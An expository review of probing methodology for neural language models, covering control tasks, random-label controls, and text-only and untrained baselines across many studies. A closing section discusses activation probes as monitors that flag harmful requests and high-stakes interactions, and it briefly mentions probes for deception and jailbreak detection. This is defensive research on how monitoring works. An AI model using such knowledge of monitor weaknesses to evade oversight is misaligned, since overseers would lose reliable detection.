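Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, give up dividing the credit. They treat a representation and a probe as one model and ask how well that model suits the task. Their measure is the Bayesian evidence, the probability that the model assigns to the observed labels before training, averaged over all the weights the probe might have:

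*p*(labels | *R*, *P*) = ∫ *p*(labels | *f*) *p*(*f* | *R*, *P*) d*f*

A probe's score, for a given type and settings, is the probability it gives the real labels. A probe that is too simple gives them a low probability. One that is too flexible also scores low, because it spreads its probability over many possible labellings, including random ones. Each representation gets the score of its best probe, so selectivity isn't needed to choose the probe.

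Immer and colleagues found that pretrained representations beat random ones on all 28 tasks. The best probe for words and pairs of words was usually an MLP, which they take as evidence against choosing linear probes by default. Even linear probes overfitted without enough weight decay. FastText beat multilingual BERT on verb tense and on every word-level task in Turkish, while BERT was better for dependency labels in all six languages.

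Outperforming random representations is weaker evidence than it seems, because Immer and colleagues drew a new random vector for every token, so the vectors carry no information. They present the result as an answer to earlier studies in which random encoders matched trained ones, but those encoders preserved information about each word and its neighbours. The baseline in which Immer and colleagues assign one random vector to each word type is closer to those encoders, though it leaves out the neighbours.

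### The same problem in recent work

The dispute has returned in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers take part of a network's internal state from one input, insert it while the network processes another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. To find the right part, they first train an alignment map that transforms the network's vectors. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

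Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Given a flexible enough map, networks with random weights matched the proposed algorithm with 100 percent accuracy, though they could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, conclude that nobody has a principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. Hewitt and Liang's question therefore also applies to interventions, because a trained map can learn the task just as a probe can. The complexity of the map needed for a perfect match does reflect the encoder, since it fell as language models trained. This is another form of ease of extraction.

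Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also find false pathways, including one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Other recent studies measure usable information, the quantity behind conditional probing. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), on how audio-language models handle tone of voice, uses this measure because reversibly scrambling a vector doesn't change its mutual information with a property but can make the vector useless to a linear classifier. Mutual information therefore can't support a claim that a model has a property in usable form.

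*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) tries to bound how much the probe itself can learn. If a probe can store *P* bits and its *N* training labels are random coin flips, its training accuracy can exceed 50 percent only by an amount on the order of √(*P*/*N*). With enough examples, a small probe can't memorise the labels. The result doesn't cover Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, where every occurrence of a word has the same label. In those tasks, the amount to memorise grows with the number of word types, not tokens, so a larger corpus does much less to prevent memorisation.

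*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) combines the two sides' methods. It trains MLPs of increasing width on vectors from robot-control models and checks whether extra width helps more on real labels than on shuffled ones. If it measures accuracy on held-out data, extra width can't help on shuffled labels, so the comparison would not reveal a probe that memorises.

Mao and colleagues start from the same observation as Pimentel and colleagues' theorem. A maths problem with one correct answer already determines that answer, so H(*Y* | *X*) = 0, and the open question is whether a model can compute it. To remove the labels from the feedback, they train the model further by reinforcement learning with randomly assigned rewards, and prove that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Any improvement must then come from the model, its prompts and chance.

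In one experiment they trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of main training and one from shortly afterwards, on identical responses and identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, its accuracy on arithmetic problems rose by an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier checkpoint's rose by 2.9. The difference must come from the checkpoints. The highest scores, such as 80 percent in one run, should be read more cautiously, because picking the best run uses the correct answers again.

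This method removes half of Hewitt and Liang's worry, because the training signal can't teach the model the answers. But it changes the model's weights, so it measures what the model can do after further training rather than what was easy to extract from the original representations. Mao and colleagues note that a gain does not show that the model already had a complete procedure for solving the problems.

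## Random-label controls in studies of large language models

Hewitt and Liang's control task relies on words that recur in both the training and test sets. But many probes on large language models read one vector for a whole prompt, often at its last token, and predict something about the prompt, such as whether the model will answer it correctly. Few prompts occur twice, so giving each one a fixed random label amounts to shuffling the labels.

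The name is still used despite this change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* has a section on control tasks and selectivity, and many recent studies cite Hewitt and Liang as the source of their controls. But these studies may assign random labels to words, prompts, positions in a text or whole sequences, and each choice tests for something different.

### One random label per prompt

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, cite Hewitt and Liang for a control that gives each question one fixed random answer letter. They studied five versions of a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Before answering, the model produces a few intermediate vectors, which are trained to resemble the relevant part of the image. They trained linear probes to predict the correct letter from the last of these vectors and from the state that produces the answer. Selectivity was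 above 25 points at the answer state in all five versions and below 10 points at the last intermediate vector.

According to the paper, a probe can beat chance on this control only through its own capacity. But each of the 191 questions occurs once, so capacity does not help on held-out questions.

The label frequencies also differ between the two tasks. The correct letter is A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always answering A scores 37.2 percent. The random letters are uniform, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A probe that learned only the most common letter would therefore have a selectivity of about 12 points. The probes at the answer state beat the 37.2 percent baseline by 11.5 to 31.9 points, while four of the five probes at the intermediate vector fall below it. The contrast between the two places remains, but in the weakest version the lead over the baseline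 is less than half the selectivity.

The published figures imply that control accuracy was below 24 percent in one case and above 31 percent in another. With 191 questions, an accuracy near 25 percent has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single draw of random letters adds a lot of noise to selectivity.

*Knowing Before Answering* also shuffles labels. Its probes predict whether five retrieved documents answer a question, fail to answer it or contradict each other. On shuffled labels, their accuracy averages 0.332, which is at chance. This result makes a leak of test labels unlikely but is evidence of little else.

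Each of the dataset's 2,391 questions appears three times, once with each label, and all three copies are on the same side of the split, so a probe gains nothing from recognising the question or its topic. However, the researchers created each "conflict" example by including both the document with the answer and a near-identical copy with a different answer. A probe could still learn to detect the repetition instead of the contradiction. Shuffled labels would give 0.33 whether or not it did, so that control can't reveal the shortcut. A better test would add examples with two near-copies that agree, and check whether the probe classifies them as conflicts.

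### Reading an answer or computing it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, draw a stronger conclusion from random labels. They ask whether reasoning models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, settle on an answer long before their written reasoning reveals it. Their attention probe takes the activations for all the tokens up to some point in the reasoning, learns how much weight to give each token, and predicts which of four letters the model will give as its final answer.

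On held-out exam questions from MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe was 87.98 percent accurate, while a linear probe that reads one token at a time was 31.85 percent accurate. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24 percent, close to the chance rate of about 28 percent. Boppana and colleagues conclude that their probes are "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation".

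The random-label result does not support this conclusion. Suppose the probe were a second large language model that recovers the question from the activations and solves it by itself. It could score very well on real labels through its own reasoning, but it would score about 28 percent on random labels because it would learn nothing that carries over to new questions. The control therefore gives the same result whether a probe reads the answer from the activations or works it out.

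The 56-point gap between the attention probe and the linear probe shows that combining tokens matters a great deal, and combining tokens is a computation. If one token carries evidence against option A and another against option C, the probe may combine this evidence before the model does.

Other results in the paper are better evidence that the probe relies on DeepSeek-R1's knowledge. The probe learned from fewer than 5,000 questions, far too few to acquire the knowledge needed to answer new ones, so most of that knowledge must come from the model. Probes also succeeded on layers 20 to 60 but not on earlier layers. The earlier layers also carry the text of the question, so a probe that solved questions from their text should have succeeded there too. This second argument is weaker for the other main model, GPT-OSS 120B, where probes on the first few layers had some success.

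The best evidence comes from interrupting the model and making it answer immediately. On MMLU-Redux, these forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1's forced answer and the probe disagreed early on, the forced answer was right more often. The model could therefore often give its final answer early in its reasoning without a probe.

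Random labels could still measure how much an attention probe learns by itself if they followed a rule that carries over to new questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects, and a researcher could give each subject one random letter. A high score would show that the probe can recognise subjects and memorise arbitrary labels for them. The researcher could instead make the letter depend on two facts, such as the subject and which of the four options is longest, to test whether the probe can combine evidence from different tokens.

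### Position in a chain of reasoning

Some studies design their controls to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. It includes two controls for the state's position. The table gives the average AUC over 25 tasks.

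| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity is 0.221 and 0.197 against the random labels, and 0.284 and 0.263 against the labels shuffled within positions. The second control shows how much a probe gains from using each position's success rate. For Llama, that gain is about 0.05 of the 0.34 by which the real probe exceeds chance, so position explains little of the result.

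Position matters somewhat more for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. It is the only task where both models' probes did better with labels shuffled within positions than with random labels for positions.

The study reports positive selectivity against the within-position shuffle for all 50 probes, but a positive value can be noise. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042. The control's AUC was therefore 0.482, slightly below the chance level of 0.5, and that gap accounts for nearly half of the selectivity.

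Two details of the design may bias the control scores in opposite directions. The control probes reuse the penalty on large weights that worked best for the real labels, which may lower their scores. Shuffling also leaves some real labels in place, which may raise the scores. If one chain of reasoning is longer than all the others in its part of the data, the states at its end have no others to swap labels with, so they keep their real ones.

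Neither control accounts for question difficulty. Most states from an easy question may be labeled as successes, so a probe could predict success by recognizing easy questions. Putting all the states from a question on the same side of the split does not prevent this. A researcher could measure the effect by shuffling labels among the states of each question, which preserves the question's success rate. Shuffling labels among states at the same word would similarly measure how much the probe's accuracy depends on which word the model has just written.

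### Moving whole sequences of labels

When a probe labels every token, neighbouring labels often depend on each other. *Refit the Probe* keeps this dependence by moving each input's entire sequence of labels to another input. Its main experiments use small four-layer networks rather than large language models, but the same dependence arises with longer texts and larger models.

In one task, the label is the number of brackets currently open. For "(())", the labels are 1, 2, 1 and 0. The first label is always 1, and each later label differs from the one before it by one, so position says a good deal about the label. If all sequences have the same length *L*, a predictor that knows only the position *t* can reach an accuracy of

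(1/*L*) Σₜ maxᵧ P(*y* | *t*)

where *y* is the label. This baseline is 24.23 percent, although uniform guessing among the 11 possible labels gives only 9.09 percent. The control probes averaged between 24.15 and 24.32 percent, and the real probes reached 100 percent.

Moving the labels does not test for counting. A linear probe can compute the number of open brackets from any representation that keeps counts of the opening and closing brackets so far, by subtracting the second count from the first. For a more demanding test, the study probed for the type of the innermost open bracket. A probe that saw only counts was 75.5 percent accurate. The study then selected test examples in which neither the counts nor the last four brackets helped predict the answer, which lowered the count-only probe's accuracy to exactly 50 percent.

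On these matched examples, probing the third layer of a transformer trained to predict the bracket type gave 96.1 percent accuracy. Probing the same layer of a transformer trained to predict only the number of open brackets gave 54.3 percent. The inputs, architecture and probing method were the same, so the difference must come from what the networks learned, which random labels could not have shown.

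### Word types in six African languages

Researchers still use controls based on word types when probes label individual words. Aduah and Meyer used one when probing seven language models, with 126 million to 550 million weights, for part-of-speech tags in six African languages. Their probe was an MLP with 50 hidden units. Selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and dipped slightly at the end.

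Aduah and Meyer's control results support, but do not confirm, their claim that the scores reflect the models' knowledge rather than memorisation by the probe. Selectivity may rise with depth partly because words become harder to identify, as they did in ELMo's second layer. Low or negative selectivity for Igbo does not show that the models know little about its grammar, although Igbo's lower tagging accuracy in earlier work is consistent with that.

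How the models split words may also affect the comparison between languages. The probe reads only the vector for a word's first fragment. In isiXhosa and other Bantu languages, many nouns begin with a prefix that marks their class, so the first fragment often shows that a word is a noun. As with the English ending "-ly", a probe could learn these prefixes from its labels and have high selectivity even if the model added little information.

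### Arbitrary outputs for causal interventions

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) extends the control task to interventions on a model's activations. These interventions aim to find a direction in the activations that controls some behaviour. For example, copying the value along that direction from a sentence about Jane into a sentence about John should make the model continue with "she" instead of "he". Some methods learn the direction by training it to produce the desired output, so they may create an effect that the model did not already have.

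The control replaces the two expected words with arbitrary ones. For the pronoun task, "he" becomes "dog" and "she" becomes "give", while the sentences stay in the same two groups. Selectivity is the effect of the intervention on the original words minus its effect on the arbitrary ones.

This control would be useless for an ordinary probe, because renaming the two classes does not change how hard they are to tell apart. In an intervention, the model itself has to produce the word, and it would not ordinarily link a person's gender to "dog" or "give". Success on the control therefore shows how far the trained direction can make the model behave in new ways.

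### Designing a control for a prompt-level probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the harmfulness of a request. The researcher writes 2,000 prompts, 50 from each of 40 templates such as "Write a story in which …". In half of the templates, 80 percent of the prompts are harmful, and in the other half, 20 percent are. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt is 94 percent accurate on 400 test prompts, ten from each template.

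The researcher could design the controls as follows:

1. Name a shortcut and work out what it could achieve. A probe that recognises the template and gives its more common label would be 80 percent accurate.
2. Find a unit that carries the shortcut and occurs in both the training and test sets. The prompts do not recur, but each template has 40 training prompts and 10 test prompts.
3. Test whether the probe can use the shortcut. Label 20 randomly chosen templates "harmful" and the other 20 "harmless", whatever their prompts say, and train a new probe. With so few templates, repeat this for many random draws and report the spread.
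4. Measure how much the shortcut helps on the real task. Shuffle the real labels among the prompts of each template, separately in the training and test sets, and train another probe.
5. Check for leaks by shuffling the labels across all prompts.

The results might look like this:

| Labels | Best possible average accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 94 |
| One random label per template | 100 | 97 |
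| Shuffled within each template | 80 | 79 |
| Shuffled across all prompts | 50 | 50 |

The 97 percent shows that the probe can easily recognise templates and memorise their labels. Subtracting it from the real score gives a selectivity of −3, which could wrongly suggest that the probe found nothing about harmfulness. A better baseline is the 79 percent accuracy with labels shuffled within templates. The real probe is 15 points more accurate, and the baseline's standard error is only about 2 points, so the probe must be distinguishing harmful from harmless prompts within the same template. If the real probe had scored 81 percent, the template alone could have explained almost all of its accuracy.

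If the researcher suspects a further shortcut, for example that harmful prompts are longer, they should shuffle labels only among prompts that share a template and have a similar length. The groups must not become too small, because a prompt alone in its group keeps its real label. Ten test prompts per template leave only about three in each of three length bands, so this control would need more prompts or broader bands.

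Another option is to train the probe on 32 templates and test it on the other 8. The probe cannot have memorized the labels of the test templates, so a large fall in accuracy would suggest that it had relied on the templates it was trained on. But a word such as "poison" may distinguish harmful prompts in every template, and testing for that requires a classifier trained only on the text.

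## Text-only and untrained-model baselines in studies of large language models

A text-only baseline is a classifier that predicts a probe's labels from the words of the input, without using the language model. Researchers use it, along with probes on untrained copies of the model, to check claims that a model represents the truth of a statement, its own deception, the state of a game or whether its next answer will be correct. Suppose a researcher collects deceptive answers by instructing a model to lie, and honest answers by instructing it to be truthful. A classifier that checks for the word "lie" in the instructions could label every example correctly, so a probe's high accuracy would not show that the model represents deception.

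Most text-only baselines use TF-IDF features. TF-IDF counts the words or short strings of characters in each text and gives less weight to those that occur in many texts. A simple classifier such as logistic regression then learns which of them predict the label. The classifier has no pretraining to supply knowledge of the world, so its predictions depend only on the wording of the texts and its training labels.

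### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used an untrained network to support a claim about a board state. In Othello, each move turns over the opponent's discs that lie between two of the player's own. Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives their lowest and highest percentage error rates across the eight layers.

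| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 to 28.9 | 25.4 to 26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 to 24.3 | 9.4 to 12.8 |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4 to 23.1 | 1.7 to 11.3 |

Always answering "empty" would give an error of about 47 percent. Probes on a randomly initialized network do much better, so Li and colleagues used that network as the baseline instead of chance. Training the network on random legal games lowered the best linear probe's error by only about 6 percentage points, but lowered the best nonlinear probe's error from 25.4 to 1.7 percent. On the randomly initialized network, the nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one, so its extra capacity was not enough to work out the board from whatever information about the moves remained. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not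 in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the representation is linear after all. A linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate with "mine" and "theirs" as labels, compared with 75.0 percent with "black" and "white". The earlier linear probes had gained little from the model's training because they used the black and white labels.

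The untrained baseline in this second study is hard to interpret. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on a random network was only 34 to 37 percent accurate. Li and colleagues' linear probes on a random network classified more than 71 percent of squares correctly, and always predicting "empty" would be right about half the time. The low score therefore suggests an error in training or scoring the probe. A better comparison is the 61.8 percent accuracy that Nanda and colleagues got by predicting each square's most common state at each point in the game.

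Garg's disc-placement baseline is much stronger, at about 80 percent accuracy. Without the placements, a baseline that uses only the square and the number of moves so far reaches 62 percent, and adding some details of the last few moves raises this to 66 percent. Much of the 80 percent comes from squares where nobody has played, which must be empty. On occupied squares alone, the placement baseline is about 65 percent accurate.

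The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92 percent of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy, while Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white closes 45 percent. But Garg trained the nonlinear probe on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, whose nonlinear probe reached 98 percent accuracy. If the test games are comparable, the probe from Li and colleagues would close about 90 percent of the gap.

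Both earlier studies also changed the network's activations to see whether its predicted moves would change accordingly. When Nanda and colleagues added a vector meant to flip one disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the vector. This is evidence that the network uses the representation, and no baseline can provide such evidence. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99 percent accuracy in linking their features to the board without supervision.

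### Truth and the wording of statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported in *The Geometry of Truth* that language models represent the truth of simple statements along a single direction. Garg trained classifiers on the words and short character strings of the same statements. These classifiers scored close to chance on most of the datasets, such as one about which country a city is in. A probe that succeeds on these datasets must draw on the model's knowledge, because it can't learn where other cities are from the labels of the training statements.

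For statements that compare two numbers, a classifier using only the wording was 97 to 99 percent accurate. It can learn that in statements such as "ninety is larger than twenty", a large first number makes the statement more likely to be true and a large second number makes it less likely. Probes trained and tested on these statements therefore provide very little evidence about whether a model represents truth.

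Testing on a different dataset is more informative. The table compares Garg's text-only classifiers with the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2, with all results in percent.

| Training statements | Test statements | Text only | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50 | 96 | 99 |
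| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |

The first two rows are strong evidence for Marks and Tegmark's claim, because the wording of number comparisons doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary. The third row shows what can happen with a narrower training set. A classifier that has learned to expect a large number at the start is wrong about every "smaller than" statement. The probe on the 13B model was wrong about 93 percent of them, so it had probably learned the order of the numbers, like that classifier.

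The last row shows a limit of text-only baselines. The 70B probe scored below chance on negated statements about cities, as if it had learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". Testing on negated statements exposed this failure. A word-counting classifier trained on plain statements could not have done so, because matching cities to countries takes knowledge of geography. Probes trained on both plain and negated statements transferred well.

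### Predicting whether the next answer will be right

Some researchers use probes to predict whether a model is about to answer correctly. A question's wording often indicates its difficulty, so Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared such probes with predictors that use only the question. The probes read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the first token of the answer. The four baselines use TF-IDF features, numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject area, and all of these plus the category of difficulty. Kazei credits a probe only with its improvement over the best baseline.

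The main test set has 784 questions, of which 143 concern well-known facts, 153 concern obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 concern events after the training data ends. Without the obscure questions, a probe could predict correctness fairly well by distinguishing older facts from newer events. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30.0 percent of the questions correctly, so always predicting failure would be right 70.0 percent of the time. Predicting success on well-known facts and failure on everything else would be right 74.5 percent of the time.

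On Qwen, the correctness probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points. It led by 3.0 points on the questions from before the cutoff and trailed by 2.5 points on the obscure ones. These differences are no larger than the variation between data splits. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because its score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four predictors. In repeated runs on balanced subsamples, the probe's lead on the full set of questions persisted, but its leads on the narrower sets were consistent with zero. The probe therefore added little information about Qwen's correctness beyond what could be predicted from the question and its category.

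Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other collections of factual questions, with its probe leading by 24.9 points on PopQA and about 21 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-1.7B's lead on PopQA was 4.4 points and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model's was 5.8, so size does not explain the gap. Llama's probe also kept 81 percent of its lead over the majority-class baseline when Kazei tested it on a dataset it was not trained on. Kazei suggests that the cause is Llama's later training, which taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer wrongly.

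Part of Llama's lead may still come from recognising famous names. Models answer questions about well-known people more accurately, but a word-counting baseline learns nothing about a name that occurs only once in the data. PopQA records how popular each subject is, so a researcher could add popularity to the baseline.

Kazei also trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probes beat the text baselines by 7.4 points for Qwen, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama, though the Llama difference is within the variation between splits. Text is a weak baseline for this task because the probe reads the state from which the model is about to compute its next token. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals start with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". In a sample of 60 answers, all 30 refusals and 3 of the 30 wrong answers opened with a typical refusal word,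 so the first token alone would have classified 95 percent of them correctly. On a larger set, the probe's average accuracy over the two classes was 87.4 percent. To show that a probe detects more than the next word, a study would have to show that the probe beats the model's own next-token prediction.

### Where the words nearly match the probe

Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to read four attributes of a user from a conversation. They took the high accuracy as evidence that the model forms an internal picture of its user. Garg trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same conversations, with these results in percent:

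| Attribute | Words only | Probe after asking the model about the user | Probe at the end of the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Gender | 92 | 94 | 91 |
| Education | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 96 | 97 | 95 |

A classifier that sees only the text does as well as the probes, within the margin of error. The conversations are synthetic, and the language models that wrote them were told to play a user with a given attribute, so the text contains many clues. Some of these clues reflect the model that wrote the text more than the attribute. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent. Llama may still represent its users' attributes, but showing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal them.

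Garg predicted coordinates from the character strings in place names and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, where probes on Llama-2 had scored 0.88 to 0.91. For places in New York City, whose names often contain a borough or a street number, spelling gave 0.33 and the probes 0.22 and 0.36, so the probes provide no evidence of a map of the city. This baseline complements the test of place coordinates in Pythia that used a random network but kept the trained word vectors.

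In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe chose among ten emotions with 63.6 percent accuracy, compared with 10.6 percent for a control with shuffled labels. TF-IDF features reached 54.6 percent and the model's input vectors 54.5 percent, so about five sixths of the probe's lead over chance was available from the words alone.

The gap between probes and text-only baselines varies by task, even within a single study. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 from TF-IDF alone for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), where a few distinctive words are often enough to classify the text. For sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.83 and the probes 0.97, since phrases such as "not bad" have to be interpreted as a whole. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) used probes to identify the kind of step a model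 takes in its written reasoning. The probes beat the text baselines overall, but not for steps that break a problem into parts, which models tend to introduce with stock expressions.

Researchers can also write test examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79.1 percent accurate on the property that each query was designed to disguise, while a classifier using short phrases and another using sentence embeddings both scored about 62 percent. Sentence embeddings come from a neural network that has learned about meaning, so they are a different kind of baseline from word counts. If the classifier using embeddings had matched the probes, Llama might still have represented the property, but a much simpler model would have represented it too.

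### Moral and social judgments

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, required one probe to beat a text baseline by a set margin. The study used pairs of sentences that differ in moral content. In 240 pairs, the difference is a single loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", and a baseline using only word counts was 86 percent accurate. In 200 other pairs, the difference depends on how milder words combine with the rest of the sentence, as when someone lies to protect a brother or to humiliate him. The baseline was 63 percent accurate on these pairs, and the probe had to beat it by at least 10 percentage points.

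On the final version of OLMo-2 1B, the probe was 85.8 percent accurate on these harder pairs. Reblitz-Richardson then trained it on pairs constructed in three of the four ways and tested it on pairs constructed in the fourth, which have almost none of the same contrasting words. The probe was 84.8 percent accurate, compared with 59.8 percent for the word-count classifier.

This shows that the probe does not depend on particular words, but word counts are a fairly easy baseline to beat. In word counts, "hurt" and "humiliate" are unrelated features, while static word vectors would place them close together. A probe could therefore transfer by detecting how positive or negative the contrasting word is. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy was at least 80 percent on every construction, including one where the more negative word marks the moral case (giving bread to a "hungry"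 stranger rather than a "wealthy" one). A baseline of averaged word vectors would show how much of the accuracy this explains.

The same study followed four probes through the early training of OLMo-2 1B.

| What distinguishes the sentences | Word-count accuracy | Training step at which average probe accuracy reached 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86 | 1,000 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80 | 2,000 |
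| Moral meaning from a combination of words | 63 | 5,000 |
| Grammaticality | 59 | 6,000 |

The properties appear in exactly the order that word counts predict. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the timing alone can't show that the model learned about moral words before it learned to combine them.

The size of the improvement also depends heavily on the baseline. Probes for the morally loaded words averaged 58.6 percent accuracy across the layers before the model was trained, and about 96 percent late in the period studied. The later figure is 37 points higher than the untrained model's but only 10 points higher than that of word counts.

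*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* applies several controls to probes for judgments about people in short stories, such as whether someone acted intentionally or could have foreseen the harm. The text baseline uses character n-grams of length three to five from the story. The probes beat this baseline at most layers in three of the five language models, but less consistently in the two smallest, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

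This text baseline is at a disadvantage because it receives the story but not the question. Many of the stories involve several people with different labels. In one, a general does not know that workers are in a building, but the officer who orders the strike does. The baseline receives the same text for both people, so it must make the same prediction. The probe, however, reads a state that comes after the question has named one of them. Adding the question to the baseline's input, with features that link the name to nearby words, would make the comparison fairer.

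The probe also reads a state that comes after the model's written reasoning, and the baseline is not given that reasoning either. This difference matters less, because probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, were slightly more accurate on average than probes after it (73.8 percent compared with 71.1 percent).

Another control multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix to reduce it to 64 numbers. According to the study, this is not a chance baseline, because the 64 numbers retain part of the original representation. A small gap between the scores for the original and compressed states would mean that the information survives compression, and would not be evidence against the model. The study does not include an untrained network.

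### Untrained copies and single dimensions

*The Signs Were Always There* uses untrained copies of its models as a baseline. It scores each concept, such as animals or countries, by how well the sign (positive or negative) of a single dimension separates the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. Of the 175 concepts, 11 passed the threshold in the untrained copy of Mistral 7B, and none did in the untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B. A second search, which groups tokens without labels, found one group in the Mistral copy, made up of unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "installed", and none in the other two.

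The untrained copies still scored above 0.50 on average. The paper attributes this to similarities between input vectors that survive random projection, and attributes the stronger effect in Mistral to its smaller vocabulary. But if the input vectors were also random, related words would start out no more alike than unrelated ones. Chance is a simpler explanation, because each score is the highest among several thousand dimensions and would be well above 0.50 by luck alone. In the trained models, the best dimension for a random set of tokens scored as high as 0.63 to 0.65. The untrained copies of Qwen and Gemma scored lower, at about 0.61 and 0.60. Mistral's smaller vocabulary may also leave fewer single-token words per concept, which would make it easier for one dimension to match them all by accident.

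### Probes as detectors and probes as evidence

Developers also use probes to flag harmful requests or risky conversations, and the most relevant baselines for these probes are other methods of doing the same job. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) compares its probes with language models prompted to act as classifiers. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes with both prompted and fine-tuned language models. It also uses a TF-IDF classifier as a lower bound, which did significantly worse than the best probe on new datasets. Many combinations of a probe and a language-model monitor beat either one alone, which suggests that each catches cases the other misses.

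A detector has to be accurate on the kind of text it will be used on, at an acceptable cost and rate of false alarms. The probe can rely on vocabulary as long as the vocabulary stays informative. If a word-counting classifier is just as accurate under those conditions, the developer can use it instead. A developer with few labels has more reason to prefer a probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, TF-IDF's AUC for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500.

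Comparing a probe with other detectors reveals little about a model's representations. A large language model that outperforms a probe may simply be better at the task, and a probe that outperforms the language model may have learned the task from its own labels. A probe can also be a useful detector without being evidence of a representation, or the reverse. Chen and colleagues' probes identify a user's age with 98 percent accuracy, which could make them useful detectors on similar conversations, but that accuracy is no evidence that the model has an internal model of the user, because a classifier given only the words does equally well. Kazei's refusal probe for Qwen beats every text baseline, so it reflects something inside the model, but it is of little use as a detector because the first token of the answer usually reveals the refusal.
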